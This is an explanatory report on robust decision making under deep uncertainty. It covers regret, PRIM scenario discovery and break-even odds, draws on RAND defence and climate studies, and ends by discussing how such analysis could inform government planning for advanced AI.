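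The analysts run every strategy in every sampled future, so three strategies and 1,000 futures need 3,000 runs. This lets them calculate each strategy's regret in each future. Lempert and colleagues sometimes divide the regret by the best payoff available in that future to get relative regret. Falling $100 short of the best result matters more to most people when the best result was $200 than when it was $1 million.

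### Finding where a strategy fails

Suppose the government in the invented case tests adaptable safeguards in 1,000 futures, and they fail in 200, meaning that regret exceeds a limit officials have chosen. Officials can't tell from the count alone what the 200 futures have in common. Scenario discovery is a statistical search for the few conditions that best separate the failures from the successes.

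Analysts most often use an algorithm called PRIM, short for patient rule induction method, which works like this:

1. The algorithm starts with a box that contains all 1,000 runs. With two uncertain factors the box is a rectangle, and with ten factors it has ten dimensions.
2. It tries cutting a thin slice off each end of each factor's range, such as the 5% of runs with the highest values. Ten factors give 20 possible cuts.
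3. It keeps the cut that leaves the highest proportion of failures among the remaining runs.
4. It goes on cutting until only a small number of runs remain.
5. It can then widen the box again, as long as the proportion of failures inside does not fall.

The method is called "patient" because each cut is small, so one poor cut does little damage. It produces a series of nested boxes, and someone who knows the subject chooses among them.

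With cuts of 5%, the box shrinks to about 180 runs after 33 cuts. Suppose that 150 of these 180 runs are failures, and that the box has only two conditions. The first is that the length of tasks AI systems can complete doubles in less than five months. The second is that officials take more than eight months to tighten a rule. Analysts describe the quality of the box with two figures:

- **Coverage** is the share of all failures that fall inside the box, which is 150/200, or 75%.
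- **Density** is the share of runs inside the box that are failures, which is 150/180, or about 83%.

Outside the box, 50 of the 820 runs fail, a rate of about 6%. An official learns much more from hearing that the safeguards usually fail under these two conditions, and seldom otherwise, than from hearing that they fail in 20% of futures.

There is a trade-off between density and coverage. If the analysts kept trimming the box, they might reach one with 100 runs and 95 failures. Density would rise to 95%, but coverage would fall below 48%, leaving more than half of the failures outside the box and unexplained. Lempert (2021), in *Decision Support for Wicked Problems*, adds interpretability as a third test, meaning that there should be few enough boxes and conditions for people to understand. A box with nine conditions might fit the data better but be too complicated for most ministers to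 remember.

Lempert and colleagues from Sacramento's regional council applied scenario discovery to the council's 2016 transport plan. The plan combined investment in transport with more compact towns, and was meant to meet goals for mobility, fairness and greenhouse gas emissions by 2035. The team fitted a simple model to the council's travel model, ran the simple model over many futures and looked for what distinguished futures in which the plan met every goal from those in which it missed at least one. The main factors were cars' fuel efficiency and how strongly the amount of driving responds to economic growth and to the cost of driving. A regional council controls none of these directly, so planners could have met every target for building and investment and still missed their goals.

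PRIM becomes unreliable when there are few runs. In a sample of 1,000, the first 5% slice contains 50 runs, but the twentieth contains only about 19. If the model is so slow that analysts can complete only 200 runs, the twentieth slice contains about four, and the algorithm chooses where to cut based on those four results. Arzamasov found that boxes from small samples are largely random, so a second sample from the same model could give a different explanation of the failures. He proposes training a second, faster statistical model on the available runs, using it to label many new futures as failures or successes, and then applying PRIM to those. In tests on a simulated electricity grid and 32 mathematical functions, this reduced the number of runs needed by 75% on average. However, the faster model mislabels some futures, and PRIM uses those labels as if they were correct.

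Other algorithms can do the same job, such as CART, which builds a decision tree that sorts futures into failures and successes. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) compares it with PRIM. CART often gets better coverage and density, but most studies have found PRIM more useful for policy work. *Taxonomy of purposes, methods, and recommendations for vulnerability analysis* (Bonham, Kasprzyk and Zagona, 2025) compares such methods by accuracy, flexibility and interpretability, and assesses interpretability by the purpose of the analysis. A long, complicated rule may be fine for an engineer's automatic alarm, but a committee deciding whether to change a law needs a short one.

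### Designing a better strategy and starting again

In the invented case, the safeguards fail mostly when AI improves quickly and officials react slowly. The government can't do much about the speed of progress worldwide, but it can shorten its own delay. It could, for example, pass a law that lets a regulator tighten the rules within three months of an alarming test result. The analysts had treated the delay as an uncertainty, but they can now treat it as a policy lever.

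The analysts then run the revised strategy in the same 1,000 futures. Suppose it fails in 90 of them instead of 200, but does a little worse when progress is slow, because false alarms sometimes lead to unnecessary rules. The analysts can't settle whether this trade-off is worthwhile, so they show officials both results. They can also apply scenario discovery to the remaining 90 failures, which may have a different cause.

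Lempert and colleagues repeated this loop several times in their 2003 study. They first tested strategies that fixed in advance how much effort would go into cutting pollution, and none was robust. Next they tested a strategy in which governments adjusted their policies every year so that pollution would stop growing by 2010 in both rich and poor countries. This strategy looked robust on the first charts.

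To look for hidden failures, they had the computer start from 500 random futures and move step by step from each towards futures in which the strategy did worse. In the worst future it found, cutting pollution in the poorer countries cost about ten times as much as it had in the past. The environment could also have absorbed nearly ten times the current level of pollution, and the poorer countries' economies could have grown by 7.5% a year. The strategy wrecked that growth to reach an unnecessary target. On a measure of worldwide human development that included the environment, it scored −7%, while a strategy with no target for the poorer countries scored 6%.

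The team responded by letting governments relax their policies whenever the yearly cost exceeded 1% of GDP, even if this meant missing the target. The new strategy, called Safety Valve, did much better in the futures where the old one had been too expensive. In its own worst future, governments did too little, pollution grew unchecked, and waves of epidemics killed large numbers of people in the poorer countries. Safety Valve scored −10% there, and even the best alternative scored −2%. Since none of the levers in the model could produce a good result, Lempert and colleagues suggested looking for new ones, such as public health measures to make people less vulnerable to a damaged environment.

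Lempert's 2019 chapter on RDM describes a later demonstration on policies for reducing greenhouse gas emissions. It considers carbon taxes, which make polluting more expensive, and subsidies, which make cleaner technology cheaper. The analysis uses agent-based modelling, in which many simulated decision makers each follow their own rules and a technology spreads through their separate choices. It also includes adaptive strategies, which change as new information arrives. Lempert identified a robust mix of taxes and subsidies.

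A mix of the two policies is a natural candidate for robustness because they depend on different assumptions about how people behave. A tax works best if people respond strongly to prices, while a subsidy works best if early buyers make a technology cheaper or more familiar to everyone else. A government that uses both can still rely on one if the assumption behind the other is wrong, but it pays for two policies in futures where one would have been enough.

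### Break-even odds

Analysts bring probabilities back near the end of the cycle, when they have reduced the choice to a few strategies and a few important uncertainties. Lempert and colleagues think people have trouble giving sensible probabilities for a long list of factors that depend on one another, but can more easily judge one or two probabilities that bear directly on a choice between particular policies.

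As in the earlier example of spending $10 billion to prepare for AI, the analyst looks for the probability at which the best strategy changes. Take the three strategies from the first payoff table in the section on regret, let *p* be the chance of severe harm, and suppose that the two milder futures are equally likely. Averaging waiting's payoffs of 100 and 80 in those futures, for example, gives 90. The average payoffs over all three futures are:

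- waiting: 90(1 − *p*)
- safeguards: 85(1 − *p*) + 45*p*
- strict limits: 50(1 − *p*) + 60*p*

Safeguards beat waiting when 50*p* is greater than 5, or when severe harm is more than 10% likely (odds of 1 to 9). Strict limits beat safeguards above the 70% found earlier (odds of 7 to 3). Two officials who put the chance of severe harm at 15% and 60% should therefore both choose safeguards. If they put it at 5% and 15%, they still need to resolve their disagreement, because it affects which option they should choose.

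*Vulnerability analysis*, an entry in an online guide to methods for planning under uncertainty, describes a similar technique for finding the closest scenarios in which the preferred option changes. If such a crossover point is far from anything people believe, they can ignore it.

The 10% figure depends on the assumed relative likelihood of the two milder futures. If slow progress is three times as likely as fast progress with mild harm, safeguands outperform waiting only when the chance of severe harm is above about 18%. If slow progress is a third as likely, safeguards outperform waiting at any chance above zero. The 70% figure stays the same because safeguards outperform strict limits by 35 points in both milder futures.

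Analysts can deal with this by using the set of all probability distributions that the people involved find reasonable. Suppose officials agree only that severe harm is between 20% and 50% likely, and that slow progress is at most three times as likely as fast progress with mild harm. Safeguards have the highest average payoff under every distribution in the set, so the officials can stop the analysis there. If the range for severe harm begins at 5%, waiting is best under some of the distributions. The analysts can then report that safeguards would average at most about 7 points less than waiting, while waiting could average as much as 25 points less than safeguards. Officials may find it easier to decide with those two numbers than to narrow the range.

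Lempert and colleagues used break-even odds to decide whether the failures of Safety Valve were a reason to drop it. They drew 5,000 futures by Latin hypercube sampling and kept the 2,278 in which the size of the world's population was plausible. Safety Valve failed in 51 of these, meaning that its regret was above 2%. They then found the strategy that did best on average in those 51 futures, which was to enforce somewhat looser pollution targets whatever they cost. The expected regret of each strategy is

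(2,227 × E₁ + φ × 51 × E₂) / (2,227 + φ × 51)

where E₁ is the strategy's average regret in the 2,227 futures where Safety Valve succeeds, E₂ is its average regret in the 51 where Safety Valve fails, and φ is how many times likelier each failing future is than each of the others.

If φ is 1, all the futures are equally likely and Safety Valve has the lower expected regret. The alternative becomes better only when φ is nearly 10. To prefer it, decision makers would have to believe that the 51 failing futures have a combined chance of about 18%, instead of the 2% they get from equal weights. No expert can say whether that is true. But it is a far narrower question than how likely each growth rate and pollution level in the model is, and people who have seen a description of the failing futures can at least form an opinion about it.

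### The role of public deliberation

Analysts have no special authority to choose the measures, decide what counts as failure or judge whether a break-even probability is too high to worry about. RDM therefore includes a process called deliberation with analysis, in which the people affected by a decision discuss how to frame it, analysts produce results for that framing, and the group reconsiders in light of the results.

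In a 2025 paper for RAND, Lempert puts this process at the centre of the method. He argues that predictions can undermine trust when conditions are complex and deeply uncertain, and that experts and decision makers are equally sure to be surprised. He therefore wants experts to work out robust solutions with the public instead of handing over a forecast, and to consult several models without treating any one as the authority. In *How Do You Give Expert Advice in Transformational Times?* (2025), an essay for general readers, Lempert argues that people still need experts, because unaided intuition will fail when society changes so much.

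An invented example from Lempert's 2021 slides shows what such a process might produce. A town beside an unspoilt lake is considering a development that would bring money and pollution, and nobody knows how much pollution would cause lasting damage to the lake. The analysts describe three worldviews, taken from a theory about how culture affects people's attitudes to risk. Broadly, hierarchists trust official management, egalitarians see nature as fragile, and individualists trust people to adapt. The analysts look for good strategies under each worldview's assumptions and test how badly each strategy would turn out if another worldview were correct. They then design a compromise that people can support without giving up their worldview, and that egalitarians would find more acceptable. It regulates pollution at a constant level until new development becomes clean enough.

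There is little evidence for this account, attractive as it is. The lake town is hypothetical. The 2003 study used a panel of RAND experts to stand in for the public, and Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that it involved too few real participants to support policy recommendations. In 2019 Lempert wrote that RDM's impact still needed more extensive evaluation. Deliberation also takes time, and it works only if participants can see the analysts' model and its results, which would be difficult for a subject as secret as the US government's testing of AI models.

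### Where the cycle breaks

The computer can only find failures that the model can produce. Wonderland did not include education, so the team could not test a strategy of improving schools or whether a poorly educated population would make other strategies fail. To try to allow for this, Lempert and colleagues asked their panel of experts for surprises that would make Safety Valve fail, and added three of them to the model: a sudden advance in clean technology, a global epidemic, and a future generation that does not care about the natural world.

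Safety Valve survived all three, although the technology surprise made it less secure. Under that surprise, the strategy failed in 61 of 2,264 futures, and the break-even odds fell from nearly 10 to about 5. A combined probability of only about 12% for the failing futures would now justify a different choice. Lempert and colleagues concede that their experts could probably have broken the strategy with more time or a more flexible model, so surviving a few suggested surprises is weak evidence of robustness.

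A model chosen because it best fits past data can still miss important scenarios, and may be more likely to miss them. *Identifying scenarios of interest under deep uncertainty* (Kwakkel, Auping and van den End, 2026), a working paper from the Dutch central bank, explored financial stress in the euro area with several versions of a statistical model. Larger models that fitted the data better could miss important scenarios, and so could models with too few uncertain variables. This matters for AI because the past data come from a period when systems were much less capable, so a model could fit them very well and still leave out whatever goes wrong next.

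The ranges are another weak point, since someone has to choose their endpoints. In the invented case, suppose the analysts let the doubling time vary from 2 to 12 months and the officials' delay from 0 to 20 months. The box, with a doubling time under five months and a delay over eight, then covers 30% of one range and 60% of the other, or 18% of the futures. If a cautious colleague extended the doubling-time range to 22 months, the box would cover only 9% of the futures. Assuming the safeguards failed as often as before outside the box, the overall failure rate would drop from 20% to about 13%, and the strategy would look much safer only because the sample included more slow futures.

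*Deep Uncertainty*, a set of university lecture notes, treats the range of scenarios in such a calculation as equivalent to a probability distribution. An analyst who samples evenly between 2 and 22 months in effect assumes that a doubling time of 20 months is as likely as one of 4 months. The conditions that define the box depend much less on the sampling than the failure rate does, so they are better to report.

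The break-even odds in the 2003 study have the same weakness. If the sample had contained half as many failing futures, each would have needed to be nearly 20 times as likely as the other futures, instead of nearly 10. Their combined chance would have stayed at roughly 18%, so it is the more dependable figure.

Different measures of robustness can also rank strategies differently on the same runs. Safeguards came first in the earlier count of futures, which limited regret to 20 points. If the analysts instead limit relative regret to 20%, safeguards fail in the severe future, where they fall 15 points, or 25%, short of the best payoff of 60. They then pass in only two futures, the same number as waiting. Relative regret gives more weight to futures in which every strategy does poorly, and a government could reasonably choose either measure.

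Minimax regret is sensitive to extreme futures and could produce yet another ranking. Because the analysts have already stored all the runs, they can recalculate the results under several measures with almost no extra computation. If the same strategy ranks first under every measure, officials don't need to agree on a measure. Otherwise, they have to decide which measure reflects what they care about, and they should do so before they know which strategy ranks first under each.

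## What defence planners did with these methods

Armed forces have used these methods longer than anyone else, so their experience is the best evidence of whether officials act on the results. RAND analysts were applying exploratory models to weapons purchases in the mid-1990s, several years before the 2003 study of growth and pollution. But the three RAND studies described here demonstrated or recommended a method and did not determine any purchase. The Pentagon also ran its own large scenario process, which influenced Pentagon leaders much less than its founders had hoped.

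### A weapon mix with 196 good answers

In 1996 the Pentagon was working out how many weapons of each type it needed to attack targets deep in enemy territory. Brooks, Bankes and Bennett (1997) used this problem in *Weapon Mix and Exploratory Analysis* to compare two ways of using a computer model. They worked with an existing model and data similar to the Pentagon's, and said they were not recommending purchases.

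The model takes a list of aircraft, weapons and targets and calculates which aircraft should attack which target, with which weapons and in what order, to end the campaign as early as possible. The researchers ran it on a war in South-West Asia in 2001, assuming good weather and no aircraft losses. On their best estimates, the campaign took 22 days and needed 15,502 of what they called Weapon 1, 6,960 of Weapon 2 and 5,003 of Weapon 3.

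Relying so heavily on Weapon 1 would be risky if an enemy could jam it, so the planners lowered its reliability in the model. They also reduced the number of flights and slowed the arrival of aircraft. The campaign grew longer in small, predictable steps, but as Weapon 1 became less reliable, the recommended quantity of it fell, rose, fell and rose again.

Brooks and colleagues argue that it would have been wrong, and expensive, for an official who saw this to conclude that the model was faulty, that the data had to be more precise, or that the Air Force should buy enough weapons to cover every case. They took the weapon mixes the model had recommended for three levels of reliability and tested each mix at every level.

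| Mix recommended for | Weapon 1 | Weapon 2 | Weapon 3 | Days at 90% reliability | Days at 85% | Days at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% reliability | 12,781 | 9,570 | 5,794 | 22 | 22 | 23 |
| 85% reliability | 12,927 | 9,617 | 5,206 | 22 | 22 | 23 |
| 80% reliability | 12,446 | 10,291 | 6,101 | 22 | 22 | 23 |

The three mixes do equally well to the nearest day. The model outputs a single best mix even if it beats the others by only a fraction of a day, so a small change in the inputs can produce a quite different list of what to buy.

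The researchers then searched for every mix that finished the campaign in 22 or 23 days, and found 196 of them. The results showed how far one weapon could replace another. Bombers in the model carry only Weapons 1 and 3, for example, so a force with few of Weapon 1 needs many more of Weapon 3. Some mixes worked whether Weapon 1 was 100% or 90% reliable, so a buyer could choose one without knowing which figure was right. Others fitted a tight budget, and a commander who distrusted Weapon 1 could pick a mix that used less of it.

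This study clearly shows why a planner should look for a robust choice instead of the best one, but it is narrow. The researchers varied three uncertain factors but always assumed good weather and no losses. They also illustrated how a mix could suit two different theatres of war, but they made up the results for the second. A mix that can tolerate a 10-point drop in reliability may still fail in a different theatre.

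### Planning for tasks instead of one predicted war

In *Scenario Planning and Strategy in the Pentagon* (2019), a monograph for the U.S. Army War College, Michael Fitzsimmons describes how the department planned in those years. Fitzsimmons is a defence analyst who had advised Pentagon officials on strategy. He writes that before 2002 the department based its requirements mostly on a single pair of possible wars, one with Iraq and one with North Korea. In capabilities-based planning, planners instead start from kinds of task, such as stopping an armoured invasion, and assess how well the forces would do each one under many different conditions.

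Paul Davis reviewed two decades of such work for RAND in *Lessons from RAND's Work on Planning Under Uncertainty for National Security* (2012). In his account, analysts first explore the whole range of conditions that the forces might face. They look for conditions in which the forces would do badly or unusually well, and think of ways to improve. Then they compare portfolios of investments to find one that deals with the variety of challenges at an acceptable cost.

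In an invented example, analysts study how to stop an armoured invasion. They combine five possible warning times, four levels of access to allied bases and three sizes of invading army into 60 cases. The present force succeeds in 25 of them. Spending $5 billion on more bombers would raise this to 31, while spending it on equipment stored near likely battlefields would raise it to 44. A planner who looked only at the expected war, with three weeks of warning and every base open, might see no difference between the two options because the present force already wins that war.

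The budget is essential to the method because without it planners could list a new capability for every weakness, and no force can afford them all. Davis argues that a strategy should provide flexibility for other missions, adaptiveness to unanticipated circumstances, and robustness to shocks. He uses "robustness" more narrowly here than RDM's developers usually do.

Lempert, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty*, applied the full RDM cycle to air-launched munitions as a proof of concept. Their model assigned weapons to targets and simulated air campaigns in thousands of possible futures, each covering 20 years. They began with a broad range of munitions mixes and used the results to build mixes that might be more robust. They then tested the new mixes over many futures and described the scenarios in which those mixes were vulnerable. One strategy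 proved robust over a wide range of futures.

The 20-year period matters because a stock large enough for one campaign may leave too little for the next. The 1997 study covered a single campaign, so it could not show this. Even for a single war, the best mix depends on the budget, factory capacity and preparation time. The problem became real in 2026. Brookings' *Do low munitions inventories invite aggression?* reports that, according to Pentagon officials, the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East have used up about half the stock of some offensive weapons, including Tomahawk cruise missiles.

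A list of substitutes is more useful to a planner in that position than a single ideal mix. Brooks and colleagues suggested in 1997 that a commander short of one munition could use their table to find others that would do the same job. The 2016 work may have been better suited to deciding what to buy.

### A review for the Air Force

By 2019 the Air Force had a new organisation, the Air Force Warfighting Integration Capability, to help decide which capabilities to develop. RAND looked for analytical methods suited to the organisation's work. In *Air Force Capability Development Planning*, Leftwich, Knopman and colleagues (2019) concluded that methods for deep uncertainty, and RDM in particular, could support investment decisions when there was too little evidence to put probabilities on future threats. RAND had developed RDM itself, so its endorsement is less informative than the difficulties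 its researchers reported.

At a workshop, RAND experts and Air Force officials tried to frame a decision for robust decision making (RDM). They found the problem complex in several ways. They doubted that suitable models existed or were accurate enough, and they questioned whether the Air Force had the staff and skills. The Air Force would have to build some of the capabilities it needed for the new approach from scratch.

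The researchers therefore recommended a modest test. The Air Force would choose one timely investment decision and compare several portfolios within 8 to 12 months, mostly by qualitative analysis. The test would not need sophisticated models, or models that did not exist, of emerging technologies such as quantum computing, artificial intelligence, hypersonic weapons and directed energy.

A qualitative test is a sensible way to start, but it lacks the repeated model runs that are the main difference between RDM and a careful discussion. In 1996 the researchers had tables showing what each bomb did to each target, and could run the model 1,150 times. If no such data exist for a new weapon, experts have to judge how each portfolio would perform in each future, and a finding that a portfolio is robust can be no more reliable than their judgment.

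### How joint doctrine handles assumptions

Military staffs must handle assumptions whether or not they use RAND's methods. American joint doctrine, which guides all the services, defines an assumption as a supposition about the present situation or future events that planners take to be true in the absence of facts. Under this doctrine, commanders should treat assumptions from higher headquarters as true unless they have proof to the contrary, but should challenge any that look unrealistic. Staffs must keep reviewing their assumptions and should try to resolve them all before issuing orders.

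In *The Joker Is Wild* (2011), Marshall, a retired brigadier general who had worked on plans at US European Command, argues that this definition serves planning but neglects the decisions commanders make afterwards. An officer could infer from it that managing assumptions stops once the plan is written. Marshall also found that doctrine required assumptions to be valid but gave no method for checking them. His examples of untested assumptions include Germany's expectation in the First World War that Britain would stay out and France would fall within six weeks, and the expectation in 2003 that Iraqis would welcome the invading force.

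He proposes that staffs rate each assumption on how likely it is to be correct, how sensitive it is to small changes, how badly the plan would suffer without it, the risk to the operation, the time available and how much information is still missing. They would record the ratings in a table that links each assumption to the decision that depends on it and the information that would confirm or refute it. Assumptions that are valid but sensitive to changing conditions would also need a prepared alternative, called a branch plan.

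Marshall applies this to evacuating American citizens from a country in crisis. The commander's order may be just to bring everyone out safely. It rests on unstated assumptions, including that people can reach the collection points, that a safe haven will be available, and that the force has enough aircraft and ships. If the plan relies on hired aircraft, fighting could make them unavailable and also close the roads to the collection points, so two of these assumptions might fail on the same day. A table with one row per assumption would not show this connection unless the staff looked for it.

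Marshall's information requirements serve the same purpose as signposts, and his branch plans resemble the hedging actions in assumption-based planning. He has no equivalent of shaping actions. His longest category for available time is anything over 48 hours, whereas Army 21 looked up to 30 years ahead.

The rule about higher headquarters is the weakest part of the doctrine. Assumption-based planning asks planners to respond to signs that an assumption is weakening, but a subordinate who needs proof that it is wrong may have to wait until it has failed. The most dangerous assumptions often come from the top, as the ones about Iraq did.

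### Scenarios that Pentagon leaders did not use

In 2002 the Pentagon set up a formal process, later called Support for Strategic Analysis, to write scenarios that all the services would share. Its founders wanted to consider a wider range of wars, stop each service from choosing its own assumptions, and involve senior leaders. The process produced dozens of scenarios, and by some accounts it helped shape the Pentagon's main strategy review in 2010. Of the work described here, it came closest to affecting a large decision, although it was not RDM.

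Fitzsimmons uses the events of 2011 to show that the scenario process's influence did not last. President Obama had asked for $400 billion in savings over ten years, and Congress then required slightly more. The Pentagon had to decide which missions it could still afford, which was the kind of question the scenarios were meant to help answer. The Joint Staff and the defence secretary's analysis office had both helped to run the scenario process, but when they studied the question, both chose to work from current war plans and operations instead. Officials cut every reference to the scenario products from that year's planning guidance. Fitzsimmons concludes that the process had "not much" influence on the resulting budget and strategy.

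The same year, the analysis office stopped producing the most detailed versions of the scenarios. Its director worried that the models had become so complex that even the modellers could not fully understand the results. Many officials also believed that the services used this analysis to justify programmes they already wanted. Fitzsimmons took part in the process and interviewed more than a dozen current and former officials, but he does not name them and examines only this one review in detail.

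The first scenarios included a simple version of what RDM does. They listed uncertain variables and alternative settings for each, so that analysts could see what happened when the assumptions changed. Officials dropped this feature in 2005, partly because analysts had mostly ignored it despite its official backing.

Fitzsimmons had raised a more basic objection in an earlier article in the journal *Survival*. Planners who stress that the future is unpredictable can use this as an excuse not to judge what is likely. They still have to make choices, and if they don't weigh the likelihoods, they will choose according to the preferences officials already held. Defence leaders do stress unpredictability. Robert Gates, a former defence secretary, liked to say that the United States had not once correctly predicted its next military engagement since Vietnam.

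The 2019 monograph supports the objection with work by the political scientist Arnold Kanter on the 1950s and 1960s. President Eisenhower's strategy relied on nuclear weapons, so his officials could reject a request for more conventional forces because it did not fit the strategy. President Kennedy wanted forces for a wide range of challenges. Every service could then claim that its favourite programme gave the country more options, and the defence secretary's staff had to argue against each claim separately. Fitzsimmons sees the same pattern in recent decades, and names capabilities-based planning among the reforms that the services have at times used to promote what they already wanted.

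The weapon mix study shows how this could happen with a robustness analysis. Brooks and colleagues present the 196 mixes as giving the decision maker freedom to choose by cost, risk or experience. A service with a favourite weapon could pick the mix that contains the most of it and truthfully say that this mix is acceptable under the model, but not that it is required, as the service could have said with the single answer of 15,502. Governments preparing for advanced AI should expect similar behaviour, since almost any agency can describe its existing projects as a hedge against some AI future.

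Fitzsimmons wants to keep using scenarios, but he thinks one process was meant to serve two groups with different needs. People who design and buy weapons need a few detailed scenarios with stable assumptions, while leaders who set strategy need many rough ones that they can change freely. He recommends a separate process for each. The Joint Staff would develop the detailed scenarios, partly from current war plans. The civilian policy office would usually lead the strategic studies, without having to get every assumption approved.

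### The answers from RAND

RDM's developers can reply that they do consider how likely a future is when they calculate break-even odds near the end of an analysis. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes the method as combining scenarios with probabilistic risk analysis.

Popper (2022), in *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process*, shows how this might look to a senior official. He plots the regret of four courses of action against the odds of one stressful scenario, from 100 to 1 against to 100 to 1 in favour. One course has higher regret than the others at almost all odds. Another does well when the scenario is unlikely, and a third when it is likely. The fourth is rarely the best but is second best at most odds, which makes it a hedge. An analyst looking for the best strategy under one or two sets of odds would probably never have considered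 it.

RDM need not excuse officials from judging what is likely, because the choice shown in this chart depends on that judgment. But an official who calls the odds unknowable and takes the hedge has avoided the question in the way Fitzsimmons describes. The hedge may still be the right choice, but the official should be able to explain why neither end of the chart is more believable.

In his 2012 review for RAND, Davis describes what policymakers should demand from analysts. Analysts often list their assumptions, wait for policymakers to agree, and then present results. Davis considers this inadequate even if the assumptions are reasonable. He wants analysts to check that leaving out something uncertain has not changed the conclusions, to identify reasonable hedges, and to persuade policymakers that hedging is worth more than a final improvement to the plan for the expected case.

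Others think defence planners should try harder to forecast. RAND's *Better Defense Planning Could Use Statistics* (2022), a commentary published after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, argues for using statistics to look ahead. It recalls that officials had expected to name China as the main threat and the Pacific as the most likely theatre, but then had to plan for deeper involvement in Europe as well. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had earlier forced the military to expand quickly. Given these surprises, a planner could reasonably try to improve forecasts while not relying on them.

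Popper agrees with much of the criticism of the Pentagon's scenarios. He writes that they were costly, that all the services had to negotiate and approve them, and that nobody wanted to reopen them afterwards. The process therefore removed the uncertainty it was meant to explore. He proposes a different process for the whole national security establishment, from diplomats to intelligence agencies.

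Under Popper's proposal, officials first describe the future they want and the ways of reaching it. They use assumption-based planning to compare these options by their load-bearing assumptions. Analysts then run the RDM cycle on the most promising ones, and officials keep collecting evidence and adapting after they choose. Intelligence agencies would spend less effort predicting what will happen and more on identifying which developments could defeat a policy and how to make it less fragile. Popper insists that the agencies would not be giving policy advice.

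Many questions in diplomacy have no computer model. Popper proposes asking experts to write down the causes and effects they already have in mind. One diplomat may believe that sanctions weaken a hostile government within two years, while another believes they rally the public behind it. Analysts would treat these as two versions of the model's relationships and test each policy under both. Popper expects critics to call such models improvised, and replies that officials already argue from them without stating them.

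That is a good reply, because a written belief is easier to challenge than an unspoken one. But it doesn't help with beliefs that all the experts share, since nobody would propose an alternative to test. Popper also acknowledges that no complete example of his process exists in the national security establishment, so nobody knows whether senior officials would pay more attention to his charts than they did to the scenarios.

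### Cost, secrecy and incentives

The analysts' work took longer than the computing. The weapon mix study needed 1,150 runs of 35 to 150 minutes each, which took four or five days on 8 to 13 workstations. The analysts spent ten weeks on the study, even though they had borrowed a ready-made model and data. The Pentagon's shared scenarios took far more effort because many offices had to agree on every assumption, down to how much aircraft parking an ally would provide at a commercial airport. According to Fitzsimmons, the department at times put more work into preparing scenarios and data than into analysing them.

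Offices fought over these details because the scenarios tended to become final. Managers described the scenarios as starting points for analysis, but often little further analysis followed, so an assumption that survived the negotiations could affect a service's budget. The easiest way to end a dispute was to compromise. If the Army and the Marines both wanted a mission, the scenario gave some of it to each. If somebody proposed drone swarms, the scenario writers could turn to another method because existing doctrine did not cover swarms.

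Secrecy is another problem. Leftwich and colleagues advised the Air Force to set the classification of its test high enough to include important developments and low enough for the necessary analysts and decision makers to take part. In RDM, a small group with high clearances will think of fewer futures to test. But if planners leave out a secret weapon so that more people can take part, the analysis may miss the development that would most change the answer.

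Even people with access may not see the doubts. Junior analysts know which sources are weak, but the summaries that reach their superiors leave out the reservations. Popper calls this "uncertainty absorption", a term borrowed from the economist Herbert Simon. RDM could help, because a senior official with the time and clearance could ask to see the individual runs behind a chart.

Popper also observes that organisations often launch foresight offices with much publicity and then neglect them, because busy colleagues see them as a distraction. The offices that survive have persuaded other departments to ask for their work. Davis wants policymakers to create that demand by requiring their organisations to analyse uncertainty properly. In a study required by Congress (RAND, 2016), he proposed that an elite team, led jointly by the Pentagon's policy and analysis offices, oversee scenario work.

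Fitzsimmons doubts that reform can depend on reorganising the Pentagon, which is very difficult, or on its most senior leaders taking an interest in analytical methods, which they seldom do. His own plan needs less from those leaders, but it has a drawback. If the civilian policy office runs strategic studies without the services' approval, it can test assumptions that the services dislike, and the services will find it easier to dismiss the results.

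## Computer models of AI risk and what a robustness analysis needs

When RAND and the Air Force tried to frame a decision for RDM, they doubted that suitable models existed. Climate researchers, by contrast, have many published models linking economic growth, emissions, warming and damage, but their results differ on how fast to cut emissions. A 2026 study shows how analysts can use such a collection, and sets a standard for the much smaller set of models about AI.

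### One hundred models of the climate

Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, built 100 models by combining published parts. They used every combination of five projections of population, growth and emissions, two climate models that turn emissions into temperatures, two estimates of what it costs to cut emissions, and five estimates of the economic damage from warming.

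The team treated each combination as a possible description of the world, without assigning it a probability. For each one, they calculated the path of emissions cuts up to 2300 that maximized expected welfare, averaging over the smaller uncertainties that have published probabilities. This produced 100 candidate policies. They then tested every policy in every model, 10,000 pairs in all, and chose one by minimax regret.

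That policy eliminates net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. About 80% of the candidates take longer, and 30% take until after 2100. Under the chosen policy, peak warming averages 2.2°C above pre-industrial levels and is 2.6°C in the worst of the 100 models. Across all 10,000 pairs, peak warming averages 2.6°C and reaches 5°C. When the team instead gave every model equal probability and maximised average welfare, the resulting policy eliminated emissions nearly thirty years later than the chosen one.

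The two answers differ because emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much caused, on average, four times as much regret as emitting the same amount too little. The worst results came from a damage estimate in which warming slows economic growth, so losses build up over time.

As with National Grid's electricity scenarios, a few extreme futures could therefore have determined the answer. Rennels and colleagues checked this by choosing the policy with the lowest average regret instead, and that policy also reached zero emissions in 2050. They had to adjust the most influential damage estimate by hand, capping any country's gain at 500% of its GDP, because over several centuries the estimate implied that warming would make cold countries such as Mongolia and Finland thousands of times richer.

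The study does not complete the full RDM cycle. Its policies are fixed at the start and cannot change as governments learn. Both estimates of the cost of cutting emissions come from the same older model, so the team may have underexplored futures in which rapid cuts are a costly mistake. Each candidate policy is the best one for one of the 100 models, which excludes compromises that are second best in most models but best in none. The team calculated the equal-probability policy only for comparison and did not rank it with the others.

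### What exists for AI

Several researchers have proposed similar work on AI. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends that governments write a broad set of AI scenarios and list the capabilities that each would require, as American emergency planners already do for other disasters. Because no budget could cover the whole list, governments would favour capabilities that are useful in many futures, along with cheap protection against the most severe ones. They could use RDM to choose. The paper gives advice on how to plan, and the analysis has yet to be done.

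*Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a series on the Effective Altruism Forum, introduces AI governance researchers to simulation models of technology and society, such as agent-based models. The series is a guide to methods, and its overview gives no findings about any particular policy. People working on AI safety have suggested an open-source model that policy groups could adapt to test their own plans against thousands of futures. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a completed RDM analysis of an AI policy.

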